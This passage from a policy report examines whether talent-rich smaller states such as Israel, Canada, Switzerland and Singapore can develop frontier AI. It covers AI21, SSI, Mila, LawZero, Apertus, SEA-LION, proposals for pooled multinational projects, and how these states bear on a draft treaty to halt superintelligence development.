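Accounts of what Nebius paid for also differ. AI21 describes a commercial contract under which Nebius will build Maestro into its cloud service. Sources quoted in Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* describe something close to an acquihire, in which Nebius pays tens of millions of dollars and much of the engineering team moves to its Tel Aviv office. At any price below US$100 million, a deal covering all 70 remaining employees would come to less than US$1.5 million each, about a tenth of the price per employee that Calcalist had reported for the Nvidia talks five months earlier.

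Shashua announced in July that he would leave the company and its board, according to Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*.

### Why AI21 fell behind

AI21 lacked compute mostly because it lacked money. Globes reported that it owned few chips and mainly rented from large cloud companies. It could have rented more with more money, but all the capital it raised in nine years comes to about two-thirds of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. Israel's national supercomputer opened only in late 2025, when AI21 was already looking for a buyer, and was too small to make up the shortfall.

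Salaries took up much of the company's income. If each of its 200 employees cost an assumed US$200,000 a year, the total would have been US$40 million, against estimated revenue of about US$50 million. The remaining US$10 million would rent about 570 H100s for a year at US$2 per chip-hour. That is enough for the final training run of a model like DeepSeek-V3, but it leaves less than half the money for earlier experiments and nothing for other expenses.

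AI21 attributed some of its difficulty in raising more money to the war that began in October 2023. The war may have put off some investors, but it can't be the main reason, because investors were still willing to fund Israeli companies. AI21 itself enlarged its last round after the war had started. AAI, now also called doubleAI, which AI21 co-founder Shashua also co-founded in late 2023, has since raised hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation above US$1 billion. Other Israeli technology companies also raised very large rounds in 2025.

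Weak sales explain more. AI21's yearly revenue stayed below US$50 million for several years, while Cohere's reached about US$200 million and that of France's Mistral about US$400 million, according to industry estimates in Calcalist. The newspaper attributes this in part to Israel's small home market, but Cohere also comes from a fairly small country, and both companies could sell abroad. Cohere did benefit from large Canadian customers such as RBC and Bell, and it concentrated on business software. AI21 divided its effort between businesses and consumers until April 2025, when it stopped developing Wordtune, its tool for rewriting text, a task that general chatbots could already do.

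AI21's other product, its models, competed with open-weight models that customers could download for free, including some of AI21's own. The company conceded in its May statement that its models "are not a sufficient source of income on their own".

AI21's timing was also unlucky. In 2021 a start-up could match GPT-3 with a training run that cost an estimated US$800,000, so AI21's early knowledge was valuable. Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI* describes how, within a few years, competition shifted from algorithms to computing power, chips and access to customers. AI21 then tried to sell itself after about two years of flat revenue. A price of US$2 billion to US$3 billion would have been 40 to 60 times its yearly revenue. Cohere's investors accepted a similar multiple in 2026, but Cohere's revenue had more than doubled in a year.

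Weak sales probably hurt AI21 most, because they discouraged the investors whose money it needed to pay for compute. It is much less clear that better sales would have made it a frontier developer. Cohere had several times the revenue, far more capital and government backing, and its models are still well short of the frontier.

### Billions for about fifty employees

SSI shows that investors will sometimes pay for compute for a company that has no sales. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded it in June 2024, after Sutskever left OpenAI. They planned to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than people but doesn't endanger them, and to sell nothing in the meantime.

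*When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, traces about US$8 billion raised by Safe Superintelligence (SSI) to three investments. SSI raised US$1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of US$5 billion, and another US$2 billion by April 2025 at a valuation of US$32 billion. Nvidia invested in July 2026. Neither company disclosed the amount, but Bloomberg put it at US$5 billion, according to Verdict. Some reports give a total of US$7 billion, and FutureSearch warns that one website has published a fabricated figure of US$14.1 billion.

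| | AI21 Labs | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2017 | 2024 |
| Capital raised | US$336 million | about US$8 billion |
| Last known valuation | US$1.4 billion (2023) | US$32 billion (2025) |
| Staff | about 200 at the start of 2026, 70 after May | a little over 50 |
| Capital raised per employee | US$1.7 million (with 200 staff) | about US$160 million |
| Main source of compute | rented cloud services | Google's TPUs, with Nvidia chips to come |
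| Models released | Jurassic, Jamba and others | none |

These investors were mostly paying for Sutskever's record, which included work on AlexNet, the GPT models and the research that led to OpenAI's o1. AI21's founders were distinguished scientists and entrepreneurs, but none had led research at a frontier laboratory. A country can therefore have plenty of good researchers and still lack the few people investors will back with billions before seeing a product.

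According to FutureSearch, Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in June 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross, one of SSI's three founders and then its chief executive, left for Meta. Sutskever took over as chief executive.

SSI's compute has come from the same American companies that invested in it. In April 2025, Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that SSI mainly used Google's TPU chips, which Google's cloud business had agreed to supply. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* explains that the July 2026 deal moves SSI towards Nvidia, which will give it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI systems. Nvidia will probably get some of its investment back as payment for chips.

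### Back to research, with a much larger computer

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that new ideas drove AI progress from 2012 until about 2020, that larger scale drove it until 2025, and that a second age of research begins in 2026, give or take a few years (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

Sutskever argues that the success of GPT-3 convinced companies that more data, parameters and compute would reliably produce a better model. This was a safer investment than paying researchers to look for something new, so most companies took the same approach. But the supply of text for pre-training is limited, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do. He also thinks that today's models generalise much worse than people, because they need far more examples to learn a skill and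 can do very well on a test but make elementary mistakes in similar work. If he is right, researchers will have to find a better way for models to learn.

He also argued that this search needs a lot of compute, but not the most in the world. The first transformers, for example, needed dozens of chips at most. The leading companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, so a laboratory with one project and no customers can come closer to them in research than its total budget suggests.

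SSI's own plans partly undercut this argument, which is attractive for a country with many researchers and few chips. In July 2026 the company announced that Nvidia's money would let it "10x our compute in the next 12 months" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). It added that its research was now worth scaling. Levy explained that deep learning happens when a small and very good team "operates a big computer".

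The plan is consistent with Sutskever's view that ideas should come first. He hadn't said that they would make large computers unnecessary, and a team with a promising method has to find out whether it still works in a large model. But the plan is evidence against the hope that a country could do only the cheap part of the process. If SSI's method works, turning it into a powerful model will still take a very large cluster, and SSI may need the cluster even to find out that the method doesn't work.

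The size of the cluster isn't public, but it can be roughly estimated. At the price assumed earlier for a national cluster, US$5 billion would buy SSI about 125,000 H100-equivalents. If that were a tenfold increase, SSI would have started with about 12,500. OpenAI had roughly 870,000 for research alone at the end of 2025. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have 0.25 gigawatts of compute in 2028. Nvidia says that Thinking Machines Lab, another new American company, has agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

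Other companies will grow too. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps rising four- to fivefold a year, a tenfold increase would shrink SSI's disadvantage by a factor of two to two and a half over those 12 months. To keep catching up, SSI would need to grow more than fourfold again the following year. Sutskever is betting that a better method will make matching competitors' compute less important. SSI has published no papers, so nobody outside the company and its investors can judge that bet yet.

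### Still no model

Investors and the press expected SSI's first model in August 2026. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in the company, said a launch was close, and on 26 August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that it would come by early the following week. FutureSearch found that no model had appeared by 25 November. A separate FutureSearch forecast, *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), noted in mid-November that SSI had also released no product, paper or public demonstration in its 29-month history.

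There is therefore no performance to report. FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown nothing by the end of 2028, the most likely of the outcomes it considers. It expects SSI to have a frontier-class model around June 2030. These are one forecaster's judgements about a very secretive company, so they are weak evidence.

SSI's silence fits its plan to skip ordinary products. Sutskever softened that plan in the 2025 interview, saying that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve releasing it gradually. On present evidence, SSI doesn't qualify as a frontier developer. Nvidia invested after seeing some of SSI's research, which suggests that the research is promising, but Nvidia also gains a large customer that had mainly used a competitor's chips.

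### What Israel gets from the Tel Aviv office

SSI has a small, well-qualified staff in Tel Aviv. Globes' *SSI Israel hires first senior researchers* reported in March 2025 that the first recruits included Yair Carmon, a machine-learning researcher on unpaid leave from Tel Aviv University, and several people from Google. A month later, Globes' *SSI hiring dozens in Israel* (2025) reported that the company was hiring "many dozens" more in the city. SSI doesn't publish how many people work in each of its two offices. It had only a little over 50 employees in total in August 2026, so either it hired far fewer people in Tel Aviv than planned or a large share of its staff work there.

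SSI's Tel Aviv office is a minor source of jobs compared with Nvidia, which already employs about 5,000 people in Israel and plans a campus for up to 10,000. But the office offers work that is rare outside the United States and China. An industry executive told Globes that SSI has no team leaders and no real separation between Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and that everyone works on one project. If that is still true, SSI's Israeli researchers know the whole method and will gain experience with a very large cluster, which most branch offices don't offer.

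SSI's secrecy keeps most of this knowledge inside the company. Its employees don't name their employer on LinkedIn, and students and other Israeli companies can't learn from their work without published papers. Tel Aviv University also loses a teacher while Carmon is on leave. The university will benefit if he returns with knowledge he is free to use, which depends on his contract and on how much SSI eventually publishes.

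New companies could be a larger benefit. AI21 offers some precedent, because several of its senior researchers left to start or join new ventures. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a co-author of the Jamba paper, co-founded AAI with Shashua. AAI is developing a tool that rewrites software to run faster, and the company says it sped up Nvidia's code by an average of 3.5 times in a trial. Israel kept some of its best people in AI after AI21 declined, but their new work doesn't replace a developer of large general-purpose models.

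The Israeli government has little control over SSI beyond a host government's usual powers over a branch office. Israeli law limits the transfer abroad of know-how developed with government research grants, but a company with billions of dollars has little reason to apply for one. Israeli investors such as OurCrowd hold shares, but American companies and funds provided most of the money. NVIDIA (2026), which announced the July deal, doesn't say that any of the new chips will be in Israel. It says Nvidia had "rare access" to SSI's research before investing, and no public report suggests that the Israeli government has had similar access.

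SSI could also move its Israeli work to Palo Alto fairly easily, because the rest of the team already works there. Some of the Tel Aviv researchers might stay and found an Israeli company instead. They would know more about frontier research than AI21's engineers did in 2017, but they would need their own investors and a supplier willing to sell them more than 100,000 chips.

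## The public route: Mila, Switzerland, Singapore and pooled projects

A public laboratory doesn't need the customers that AI21 lacked or investors as patient as SSI's. Canada supports a large research institute, Switzerland trained its own language model on a public supercomputer, and Singapore adapts foreign models to regional languages. None of these programmes aimed for the frontier. Some researchers argue that middle-sized states could reach it by pooling their money, chips and staff.

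### Mila: many researchers, few chips

Mila (2026) describes itself as the world's largest academic research centre for deep learning, with a community of more than 1,500 people. Yoshua Bengio founded the Montreal institute, which grew out of a partnership between Université de Montréal and McGill University. It is a non-profit supported by the Canadian and Quebec governments.

Most of these people are professors and students, so Mila can't direct them as a company directs its staff. Professors choose their own topics, doctoral students need papers of their own, and nobody can assign 300 of them to one model for two years. This freedom suits the search for new ideas better than it suits long engineering projects. Bengio's group produced the attention mechanism under similar conditions. The group also wrote Theano, one of the first widely used software libraries for training neural networks,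 but stopped developing it in 2017, after Google and Facebook had assigned large teams to rival libraries.

Mila's researchers also have little compute. The 2021 federal budget set aside C$40 million over five years for computing at Mila and its sister institutes in Toronto and Edmonton. At US$40,000 each, that would have bought about 700 H100-equivalents for the three institutes combined. The federal government has since promised C$200 million for existing public systems, but those systems serve researchers across the country.

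In May 2026 Mila and Cohere announced plans to work together on better ways to measure how well a model handles Quebec French and the culture around it. The collaboration does not cover training models, and Mila has announced no plan to train a frontier model. It contributes to model development mainly through its papers and the people it trains.

### LawZero: a safety laboratory with its own compute

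LawZero, a non-profit that grew out of Mila, can direct its staff towards a single goal. Bengio launched it in June 2025 with 15 employees and US$30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). By July 2026 it had about 40 employees and hoped to have 100 within a year (Patriquin, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, 2026).

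LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system intended to judge what is true without having goals of its own. Ordinary language models learn by imitating human text, but LawZero wants Scientist AI to learn from statements marked as true or false, which should make it less likely to flatter or deceive. The first product would be a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit.

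A guardrail doesn't have to be a frontier model, but it must be able to interpret the plans it evaluates. Supervising the strongest agents may therefore require a model nearly as capable as they are. LawZero has said it will spend most of its money on compute.

LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million (about US$214 million). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and for dedicated computing from two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. At US$2 per chip-hour, the full amount would rent 38 times the chip time used in DeepSeek-V3's final training run, so LawZero could train a respectable model from scratch. But it is less than half the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin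 that "maybe" the work would lead to a new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude.

### Apertus: a national model on a public supercomputer

Switzerland is the clearest case of strong universities training a large model on a public supercomputer. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two federal universities, built the model, Apertus, with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The *Apertus* paper (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors.

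The centre's Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a central processor with a GPU similar to an H100. The team trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The larger one ran on 2,048 to 4,096 chips over several months and took about 6 million chip-hours, leaving out failures and downtime. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate its training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly above the result of the simple formula, which ignores some of the work in the attention layers. Dividing this by what the chips could have done at full speed gives their utilisation:

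6.74 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32%

This is near the bottom of the usual 30–50% range for large runs. The team thinks it could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads, which implies about 21% overall. At US$1.50 to US$3.00 per chip-hour, 6 million chip-hours would cost US$9 million to US$18 million.

Much of the work was finding faults. Slow file storage held up the chips, a bug in Nvidia's driver caused unpredictable slowdowns, and another in the Linux operating system crashed whole machines. Even after repairs, something failed every few hours, so the team had to save its progress regularly. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely loses work. A standard formula balances the two:

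best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving takes 10 seconds and failures come three hours apart, the best interval between saves is about eight minutes. The engineers in Lugano now have this kind of experience.

The team also followed stricter data rules than most developers. It used only openly available text and left out websites whose owners had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, even if an older copy predated the block. It also filtered out toxic text and personal information. During training, it used the Goldfish objective, which skips some tokens when calculating the model's error. Because the model isn't trained to predict those tokens, it has trouble reproducing passages word for word. In tests, this prevented verbatim recall even of passages that appeared 128 times in training.

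Apertus's training text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was in languages other than English. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus led other fully open models on multilingual tests and beat some open-weight models that don't publish their data. The larger Apertus did worse on safety, complying with 31.9% of harmful requests on the HarmBench test, compared with 10.6% for Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen2.5. The team left protection against deliberate misuse to whoever deploys the model, because anyone can strip the safety training from an open model.

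Apertus is also a small test of whether talent can replace compute. The researchers used a new activation function (the formula that shapes each artificial neuron's output) and a different method for adjusting the parameters. In trials on small models, these changes improved training efficiency by 30–40%, which is a good result but far smaller than the 80-fold gap in compute.

The team could not have closed that gap even with all of Alps. Running every chip for 100 days at 32% of full speed would have provided about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 used in 2023 but one-seventeenth of the estimate for Grok 4.

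The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) explains that the team continued training the existing models, using 2 trillion more tokens for the larger one. The new version accepts images, can reason before it answers and handles texts four times as long. The extra training added about 13% to the model's total compute, while the largest AI training runs probably grew three- to fourfold between the two releases. A full successor, Apertus 2, should follow in "months, not years".

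The builders don't regard the widening gap as a failure. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the CSCS (2026) announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a Basel newsroom uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

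### Singapore: adapting other countries' models

AI Singapore, the national programme, trained its first SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) models from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. For the second version it started from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 instead, and it has built on foreign models ever since. *SEA-LION*, a paper on the third version, describes how the team continued training Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 on 200 billion tokens of English, code and regional languages.

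The programme later turned to Alibaba's Qwen models as well. According to TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025), Alibaba had trained the base model for one version on 36 trillion tokens, and the adapted model received another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages. With 32 billion parameters, the two stages took roughly:

- base model: 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP
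- regional training: 6 × 32 billion × 100 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²² FLOP

The base model needed about as much compute as the larger Apertus. The regional training needed 1/360 as much. At 40% of full speed, that is about 13,500 H100-hours, which would cost US$20,000 to US$40,000 to rent. Salaries, data collection and testing must have cost far more.

The results are good for the intended use. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports that a version based on Gemma 3 ranked fourth of 55 models on SEA-HELM, a set of Southeast Asian language tests, and first in Tamil and Filipino. This version runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. AI Singapore helped create SEA-HELM, so the tests measure what the programme set out to improve.

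The 2026 model skips the extra pre-training. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes post-training Qwen3.6-27B in English and regional languages, partly through a form of distillation that trains the new model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities provide more information than the teacher's text alone because they also show which other tokens were likely.

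A small state that mainly wants public services in its own languages is usually better off adapting an existing model than training one from scratch. It can spend its money on data and tests that foreign companies neglect, and switch to a better base model when one appears. Training from scratch makes more sense if the state needs to know exactly what went into the model, as the Swiss team does, or wants engineers who have run large training jobs.

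Adaptation also leaves Singapore dependent on Meta, Google and Alibaba continuing to publish their models' weights. If they stopped, the programme would have little recent experience of pre-training to draw on.

### Proposals to pool money, chips and staff

Several states together could afford much more than Switzerland or Singapore can alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that countries outside the United States and China could jointly build frontier models. Its 29 authors include Bengio.

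Their economic argument is sound. The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people later use it, so ten countries can share one training run. Serving costs rise with use, but each country can pay for its own users. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost US$6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading cluster US$20.6 billion.

Their figures for existing resources are less reliable because they come from a list of known clusters that misses most of the world's chips. In October 2025, the list included 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States and 1.08 million in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that two months later OpenAI alone had more than the list's total for the United States. The ratio of 14 to 1 is still informative if the list is about equally incomplete everywhere.

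They also find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure would include a French scientist who has lived in California for thirty years, so it is an upper limit on how many of these researchers a project could "call home".

Abecassis and colleagues reject the cheaper option of adopting open-weight models because governments may stop companies from releasing the most powerful ones. This fear became more plausible in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its best models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds that Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the order. Those models were closed, however, and a similar order against an open-weight model would not affect copies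 already downloaded.

Most proposals from 2026 treat a joint frontier model as one option among several. Brookings recommends sharing large training runs and computing infrastructure but would concentrate on AI for industry and critical services, where China is strong but American companies are less entrenched. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that the right strategy depends on how fast the frontier moves and how far it is ahead of cheap alternatives. If it moves fast and is far ahead, they think some countries would do better to control something the leaders need, such as a part of the chip supply chain. A newsletter by the research group Forethought advises against a separate frontier effort because catching up with the United States looks very hard.

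Governments have so far pooled much smaller sums, such as the C$300 million for LawZero. Another initiative, Current AI, hopes to raise US$2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI, and chose Apertus to run its first chatbot, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha is a private form of pooling. Canada and the European Union also launched a broad Alliance for the Future in October, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026).

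### What a joint project could buy

If Germany, Japan, Britain, France, Canada, South Korea, Switzerland, Singapore and Israel each paid 0.1% of their national income every year, they would raise about US$23 billion annually. Germany would contribute about US$5 billion, Canada US$2.3 billion, Switzerland US$1 billion, and Singapore and Israel US$0.6 billion each.

Suppose also that they sign at the start of 2027, take a year to choose a site and two more to build, and spend US$60 billion of the first US$69 billion on the cluster. Performance per dollar has been rising by 49% a year. If that continues, an H100-equivalent will cost about US$12,000 by the end of 2029, down from US$40,000. Frontier training compute, now about 10²⁷ FLOP, would by then reach 6 × 10²⁸ to 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP if it kept growing four- to fivefold a year.

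| | Canada alone | Nine states together |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the cluster over three years | US$6 billion | US$60 billion |
| H100-equivalents at the start of 2030 | 500,000 | 5 million |
| Power, at US$38 billion per gigawatt | 0.16 GW | 1.6 GW |
| One 100-day run at 40% of full speed | 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Gap to the largest run in 2030 | 40 to 70 times | 4 to 7 times |

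Together, the nine states would be about one year behind the leaders in training compute. That is much closer than any of the four smaller states has come recently, but the estimate is generous. It uses the prices the project would pay if it bought every chip at the last moment, and it assumes a final run of 100 days. Experiments take nine-tenths of OpenAI's research spending. If they took the same share of the cluster's time, the final run would get 36 days and the leaders would have 10 to 20 times as much training compute, a lead of nearly two years.

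To match the leaders' largest run in 2030, the members would have to pay four to seven times as much, or 0.4–0.7% of national income a year. They would then have to keep raising their payments. Several rich countries could afford this for a while, so the main obstacle is political.

The members could start sooner by connecting data centres they already have, as Abecassis and colleagues suggest. In ordinary training, chips share their corrections to the parameters after every step. For a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, that is 140 gigabytes, which takes 11 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link between two countries. A training step may take only a few seconds, so the sites would spend most of their time waiting. The sites could train separately for many steps and then combine the results, but this may make learning less efficient. Abecassis and colleagues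 therefore want a few large central sites as well.

### Slow purchasing, public pay and divided control

Public projects often move slowly. Abecassis and colleagues expected five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. The European Commission announced the funding plan in February 2025 but, according to Brookings, did not open the tender until July 2026. If the nine-state project were delayed by the same 17 months, the frontier would meanwhile grow another seven- to tenfold at the current pace.

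Supporters of pooled projects cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus as evidence that governments can build difficult things together. CERN's founding states signed its convention in 1953 and had an accelerator running by 1957. But its Large Hadron Collider took 14 years from approval to first operation, and no company was racing to build a better one. Airbus is a closer comparison because it had to compete with Boeing. It started as a consortium in 1970, delivered its first aircraft in 1974 and overtook Boeing in yearly deliveries in 2003. Airbus had time to catch up because airlines keep aircraft for decades, whereas an AI model can lose its lead in three months.

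Pay is easier to solve. A public body that followed civil-service scales could not hire people who earn millions at Meta or OpenAI, but the members could set up a separate legal entity with its own pay rules. Paying 300 researchers US$1 million a year each would cost US$300 million, or 1.3% of the nine states' yearly contributions. Ministers would have to defend those salaries in parliament, and some candidates would still get better offers.

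Control is harder. If nine governments each had an independent 90% chance of approving a decision, one that required unanimity would pass only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Under simple majority rule with one vote per country, Canada, South Korea, Switzerland, Singapore and Israel could outvote the other four while paying 28% of the cost. If votes were proportional to funding, Germany and Japan would together hold 41%, and Singapore could hardly count on influencing a decision to withhold a model or sell access to it.

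CERN's council gives each member one vote and decides most questions by simple majority, although it tries to reach consensus. Abecassis and colleagues propose that governments likewise supervise the project while an appointed leadership runs it. This could work for research priorities and purchases, but it is less convincing for a model with military uses, because governments would want to decide on those uses themselves. They would also compete for the data centre and the jobs, and dividing the work between countries can cause delays. At Airbus, engineers in Germany and France used incompatible versions of the design software for the A380, which contributed to a delay of about two years.

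A joint project would also depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. Brookings says Washington might respond with new licence conditions or pressure through security alliances, and suggests that members stockpile chips and buy from several suppliers. The members would have some leverage, since European, Japanese and Korean companies supply memory and chipmaking equipment that the American industry needs. But Israel, Canada and Japan also rely on the United States for defence, and a government that feared for its alliance could leave after the others had paid for the cluster.

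## What these states mean for an agreement to slow frontier AI

If the United States and China agreed to restrain their frontier developers, a talent-rich smaller state could defect and build its own frontier model, offer a refuge to researchers and laboratories that wanted to escape the limits, or support the agreement by signing it and helping to enforce it. It could also sign but enforce the rules so loosely that it became a refuge anyway.

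### What a draft treaty would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has published a full example of such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, rather than only slowing it.

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers may keep using existing models but may not add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to them. These limits are far below the compute used to train frontier models, and developers in the smaller states would break them if they repeated some of their past projects under the treaty.

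| Project | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | Canada | 7 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ | banned |
| Apertus, larger version | Switzerland | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | banned |
| Extra training for Apertus 1.5 | Switzerland | 8.4 × 10²³ | banned |
| Jurassic-1 | Israel | 3.2 × 10²³ | allowed with approval |
| Regional training of SEA-LION | Singapore | 1.9 × 10²² | allowed with approval |

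Chip monitoring would support the training limits. Each member would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so it would be hard to break the ban unnoticed with a smaller cluster.

Countries that stayed out would get no new AI chips from members, except in rare cases. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest banning that too if necessary. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

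*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), an earlier proposal by Trager, Harack and colleagues, relies more on trade. It suggests that an international body certify each country's AI regulation. Members would not sell chips to uncertified countries or import goods made with those countries' AI. That would seriously threaten Canada, which sends most of its exports to the United States.

### Building a frontier model outside the agreement

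A defector would first have to match the existing models, because the agreement would leave them in use. Canada is the best test case of the four, since it has the most electricity and is home to a company that trains large models. Suppose it refused to sign and spent US$5 billion on a cluster, while the frontier stayed at 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the level of the largest models of 2026.

| Requirement | What Canada has | Time needed | Who could block it |
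|---|---|---|---|
| US$5 billion | no budget for a single cluster | 6 months | Parliament |
| 125,000 linked H100-equivalents | about 275,000, spread across many owners | 18 months | the American government, Nvidia, TSMC |
| A site with 136 megawatts | about 300 megawatts across all AI data centres | the same 18 months | provinces and their utilities |
| A team of about 300 | engineers who have trained smaller models | 12 of those 18 months | foreign governments and employers |
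| Experiments and the final run | some experience at Cohere | 2.8 to 6.7 years | signatories, through sanctions, sabotage or force |

The times for raising money, building and recruiting are assumptions, although 18 months is also the target in Canada's supercomputer programme. The last row follows from the size of the cluster. At 40% of full speed, it would perform about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations a day:

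10²⁷ ÷ (4.3 × 10²⁴ per day) ≈ 234 days

That covers only the final run. If the final run used 22.6% of research compute, as at MiniMax, the whole programme would occupy the cluster for 2.8 years. At OpenAI's 9.6%, it would take 6.7 years. Canada would therefore have its model five to nine years after the decision, if nobody stopped it. Different circumstances would shorten this timeline a good deal.

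| Situation | Time from decision to model |
|---|---|
| As above | 5 to 9 years |
| Canada seizes all its existing AI chips and links them within a year | 2 to 4 years |
| Canada starts five years into the pause, and chips have kept improving by 49% a year | 2½ to 3 years |
| Better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year while Canada builds | about 2½ years |
| The weights of a frontier model leak | days |

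The first estimate assumes that American suppliers would deliver 125,000 chips to a country defying an American treaty, which is very unlikely. Canada could instead seize chips already in the country, but that would shut down most of the AI services that run there. Some of those chips belong to American companies such as CoreWeave, and some can run finished models but not train them. Canada also couldn't replace the chips as they wore out. Its government would have to want a frontier model badly enough to risk its trade and its main alliance, and nothing in its present policy suggests that it does.

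Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic about an agreement that covered only the United States and China. They expect the next closest country to catch up in "a couple of years". They base this estimate on a comparison of countries' current models, which measures how far behind a country is, not how long it would take to catch up without new chips. The estimate also applies to whichever country is third, which is unlikely to be Canada.

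A long pause would help a defector mainly if chips and training methods kept improving. The draft agreement therefore bans research on more efficient AI chips and better training methods. If those bans worked, Canada would find defecting nearly as hard in the tenth year as in the first.

Leaked weights would remove most of the delay. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could copy a model with a trillion parameters in 80 seconds. Canada already has enough chips to run such a model and could use it in its own research, though that still wouldn't make Canada a frontier developer. Scher and colleagues accept that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

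Israel has far less compute for a project of this kind. Even at its full planned size, the data centre that houses the national supercomputer would take almost nine years to complete the final run alone. Nvidia has more chips in the country, but seizing them would bring Israel into conflict with its most important foreign technology employer and probably with the US government.

### A refuge for researchers and laboratories

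Moving a laboratory's staff is much faster than building a computing cluster. A researcher whose work became illegal in California could fly to Toronto, Zurich or Tel Aviv the same week, and universities and branch offices of American companies in all three cities already employ people in the field. In July 2023 Canada offered open work permits to skilled foreign workers with American H-1B visas, and it reached its limit of 10,000 applications within two days.

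Frontier AI development may depend on a small number of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and consider a few hundred of them critical. They quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget to develop a frontier model. If a third of those people moved to one city, they would shift the balance of experience more than thousands of ordinary AI specialists would.

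A laboratory's large clusters would be much harder to move than its staff or code. Under the draft, a member must announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A company that moved from San Francisco to Montreal would arrive with its staff, code and perhaps its weights, but would need Canadian chips. It could run small experiments immediately, but these often fail to show which ideas will work in a large model. A refuge would therefore be more useful for finding better methods than for training frontier models. That could still weaken an agreement, because better methods reduce the number of chips a defector in another country would need.

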